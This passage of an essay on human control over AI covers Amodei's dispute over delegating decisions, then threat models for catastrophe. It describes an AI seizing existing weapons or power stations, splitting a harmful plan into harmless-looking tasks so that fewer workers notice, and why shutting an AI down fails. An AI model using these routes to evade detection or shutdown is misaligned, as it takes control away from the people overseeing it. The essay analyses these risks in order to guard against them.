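Mills linked this view to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had told an interviewer in February that people will want AI to take over decisions on which lives and safety depend. Amodei has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had already written that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had called earlier that month for people to keep agency over the future.

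Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said he opposes letting AI govern society, but that letting it complete a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, could save lives. He wants AI to remain subject to democratic processes, and he would slow or stop some uses, including AI that develops more powerful AI without adequate human supervision. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, notes that this resembles Altman's stated position and that Axios stood by its report. Amodei pointed to his earlier support for democratic oversight, but The Straits Times notes in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that he did not address his previous remarks on the topic.

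Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. The challenge is fair because "human control" can describe anything from a person who sets the goals and checks the results to one who clicks "approve" 240 times a shift.

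The distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but many systems do both. Sending an ambulance to an address is a task, while deciding whether rural patients should wait longer so that more city patients survive is part of governing. A city could let AI dispatch every ambulance while elected officials set the priorities. But if the AI also supplied the figures on waiting times and deaths, and proposed the options, it would strongly influence those priorities. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this situation, in which politicians officially make the decisions but increasingly rely on AI for advice. Amodei's position requires a way to tell when a collection of delegated tasks has become government, and neither he nor his critics have offered one in this dispute.

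### What could prevent a catastrophe?

The best-known reply to arguments like these is the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to redesign their work around a new technology and are cautious where mistakes are dangerous. That would leave time for laws, standards and safety methods to develop. They also expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI, using audits, monitoring and limits on what each system can access.

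Physical work adds further obstacles. Building a factory takes years, and neighbours, suppliers and inspectors can see it. A secret project to build weapons would need materials, transport and electricity, any of which could attract attention. But these obstacles offer little protection when the equipment already exists. The American forces in the Iran campaign didn't have to build their missiles after the software produced a list of targets. An AI that gained control of existing weapons or power stations would avoid most of the slow, visible work.

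People can also refuse. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of how the café's staff told Mona they couldn't cook the 120 eggs it had ordered because there was no stove, and that the eggs would probably explode in the high-speed oven it suggested instead. The baristas could object because they knew what the eggs were for, but workers who see only one small part of a plan may have no reason to object.

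Suppose a harmful project needs 40 people to do one task each. If each independently has a 5 percent chance of becoming suspicious and alerting the authorities, the chance that at least one does so is 87 percent (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). If the tasks look so ordinary that each person has only a 1 percent chance, the chance of at least one alert falls to 33 percent. Hiring many people therefore risks exposing a secret plan. Dividing the work into harmless-looking tasks reduces that risk, and robots that could do the work would remove it.

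Cutting the power is the most obvious way to stop a machine, and it works well for a café, but it works badly when people depend on the machine. If an AI that balances the power grid starts behaving strangely, switching it off could black out hospitals and water pumps, so managers might leave it running while they look for the fault. After the blackout across Spain and Portugal in April 2025, engineers needed until the next morning to restore almost all the electricity, even though they knew how to do it. In a war, a country that switched off its automated defences might expose itself to attack, so each side would want the other to stop first.

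Stopping the AI also does little good if nobody can do its job. Two doctors who visited Luna's shop in June wanted to buy mugs, but Luna was offline and the employee had no authority to take a payment. They spent about two weeks trying to complete the purchase by email, and the mugs arrived broken. The employee presumably knew how to sell a mug and lacked only permission and a way to take the money. At a power company or an air-traffic centre, staff could also lose the skills needed to do the work, which would take much longer to restore.

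Institutions may adapt too slowly, or only after a disaster. Boeing changed its MCAS flight-control software after two crashes, and later 737 MAX passengers benefited. Learning from accidents works when they are limited and separate. It works less well if thousands of plants use the same AI model, because one hidden fault could affect them all at once, and it does not work for a nuclear war. Competition can also discourage caution. A company that keeps enough engineers to run its grid by hand pays them every year, while a rival that dismisses its own engineers looks more efficient until something goes wrong.

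Regulators could reduce that pressure by requiring every grid company to keep those engineers. They could also extend the idea of a stop drill by making each company run the grid with its AI turned off for a few hours when demand is low. A company that failed would learn that its staff could no longer take over, and it would still have time to train them.
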